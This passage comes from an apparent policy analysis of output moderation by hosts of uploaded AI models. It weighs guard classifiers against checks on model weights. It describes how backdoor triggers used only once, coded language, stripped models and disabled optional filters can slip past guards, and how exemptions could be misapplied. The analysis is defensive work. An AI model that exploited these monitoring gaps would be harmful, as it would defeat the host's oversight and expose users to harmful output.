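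Output moderation also helps customers with unusual but legitimate uses. Ayala's violence classifier, for example, has to read violent text but only returns a label. A filter on prompts might block the text, but a filter on replies should find nothing wrong with the label. This works only if the guard judges the reply itself, and *Safety Reconstructed* warns that some guards react to features of the prompt that often accompany harmful replies. With a guard that accepts a written policy, a host could let a security company discuss malware without allowing it for other customers.

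Output moderation takes a manageable amount of compute. A guard model has to process every exchange, and one with 8 billion parameters is as large as many of the models that customers upload. But in Wu and colleagues' test, the 0.6-billion-parameter YuFeng-XGuard scored only 4.5 points below the larger version on final replies. A host could run the small guard on every exchange and send doubtful cases to the large one.

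### The case against

Moderation requires access to the traffic, which some customers pay to keep private. With zero retention, the host can still classify text as it passes through, but nobody can reread the conversation to check a flag, which makes it hard to justify suspending an account. On a dedicated deployment, the customer's contract or encryption may keep the host from seeing any text at all. The host could ask to run a guard model inside the deployment and receive only the number of flags. If the customer refuses, the host has to rely on the checks it ran before deployment.

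A guard also acts only once the model is in use. If it misses a harmful answer, the user keeps that answer even if the host closes the account. This matters most for information that is dangerous to reveal even once. Some models can also take actions, such as sending an email or running code. Hu and colleagues point out that a filter on the reply may run after such an action, so the host would have to check each action before it happens.

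A tester has to guess a backdoor's trigger, while a guard checks the model's answer whenever someone uses the trigger. But if an attacker needs the backdoor only once, the guard has a single chance to catch it, and the account produces too few flags to stand out. The answer may also look ordinary. If a hidden phrase makes the insurer's model approve a false claim, the result is a polite approval letter, which no general guard would flag.

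*Magnet* (2026) argues that some harm can't be seen in any single response, only in an account's activity as a whole.

Action against accounts works only if the host can tell who is using them. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) explicitly assumes that its defence has a stable identity linking each user's sessions. The paper also cites a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted partly by banning the accounts involved, so bans can work in practice. They are harder to use when many people reach a model through one customer's account. The insurer's account might collect flags because a few members of the public are abusing its model, and suspending the insurer would punish the wrong party. The host could ask the insurer to attach an anonymous user code to each request, so that the insurer could block the people responsible.

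### Who can switch it off?

Moderation can replace a check on the weights only if the customer can't turn it off. An optional filter, such as Bedrock's Guardrails, won't stop someone who uploads a stripped model to get harmful answers. None of the six hosts compared earlier publicly commits to classifying every reply from every imported model, so a customer can't assume moderation makes up for the missing safety tests.

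Some customers have good reasons to change a filter. Hu and colleagues switched off the external filter when collecting test replies because they needed to know what the models would say without it. A customer with an approved purpose could turn off blocking while the host continued to classify the traffic and count the flags. The host would then notice if a company with permission to study malware began producing large amounts of sexual content about real people.

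The host should attach each exemption to an exact revision of the model, as it does with other approvals. Otherwise, a customer could get an exemption for a harmless classifier and then apply the exemption to a stripped chat model. No exemption should cover child sexual abuse material or any other content that the host may not lawfully produce or supply.

The host also has to explain its decisions, and guards help little with this. Three of the guards in Wu and colleagues' test give explanations with their verdicts, but the passages they cited overlapped little with the evidence in the text, scoring below 15 out of 100. In one case, gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flagged a general description of investment products as unqualified financial advice. The insurer could get the same kind of flag for a letter about a savings policy, and a person would have to read the letter to see the mistake.

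### Three kinds of misuse

Output moderation is a strong addition to checks on the weights when a customer deliberately seeks harmful answers. A good guard quickly exposes an account that sends many plainly harmful requests, even if the model was new and passed every scan. The host can also combine the evidence, reviewing a model that matches a known stripped one sooner than an ordinary adapter with the same number of flags. But if the customer needs only one dangerous answer, or communicates with the model in coded language, the host has a better chance of preventing harm by checking the weights before deployment.

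Moderation suits the insurer best, because the insurer has no reason to hide its traffic or disable the filter, and most of its users aren't trying to get around it. If training on claims letters has slightly weakened the model's refusals, the filter can stop many of the bad answers while the insurer fixes the model. A short test before deployment is still worthwhile, because it can find the problem before a member of the public does. Neither a general filter nor a refusal test would show whether the letters misstate what a policy covers, so the insurer has to check that itself.

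Published models need checks on the weights most. The host can improve moderation of these models by counting flags for each revision across all the accounts that use it. If ten customers each get one flagged answer from the same adapter, the combined count can make the adapter look suspicious even though no single account does, and the host can withdraw it from everyone. This doesn't protect the first victims, or people who download the adapter and run it on their own machines, where the host has no traffic to moderate.

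Output moderation comes too late for image adapters that produce child sexual abuse material, because the host's machines have already made the image by the time a filter examines it. A filter on prompts can stop some requests, but an adapter trained on such material might produce it in response to an innocent-looking prompt. The host therefore has to examine image adapters before anyone uses them, by scanning the weights or using a method such as Gaussian probing, which creates no image.
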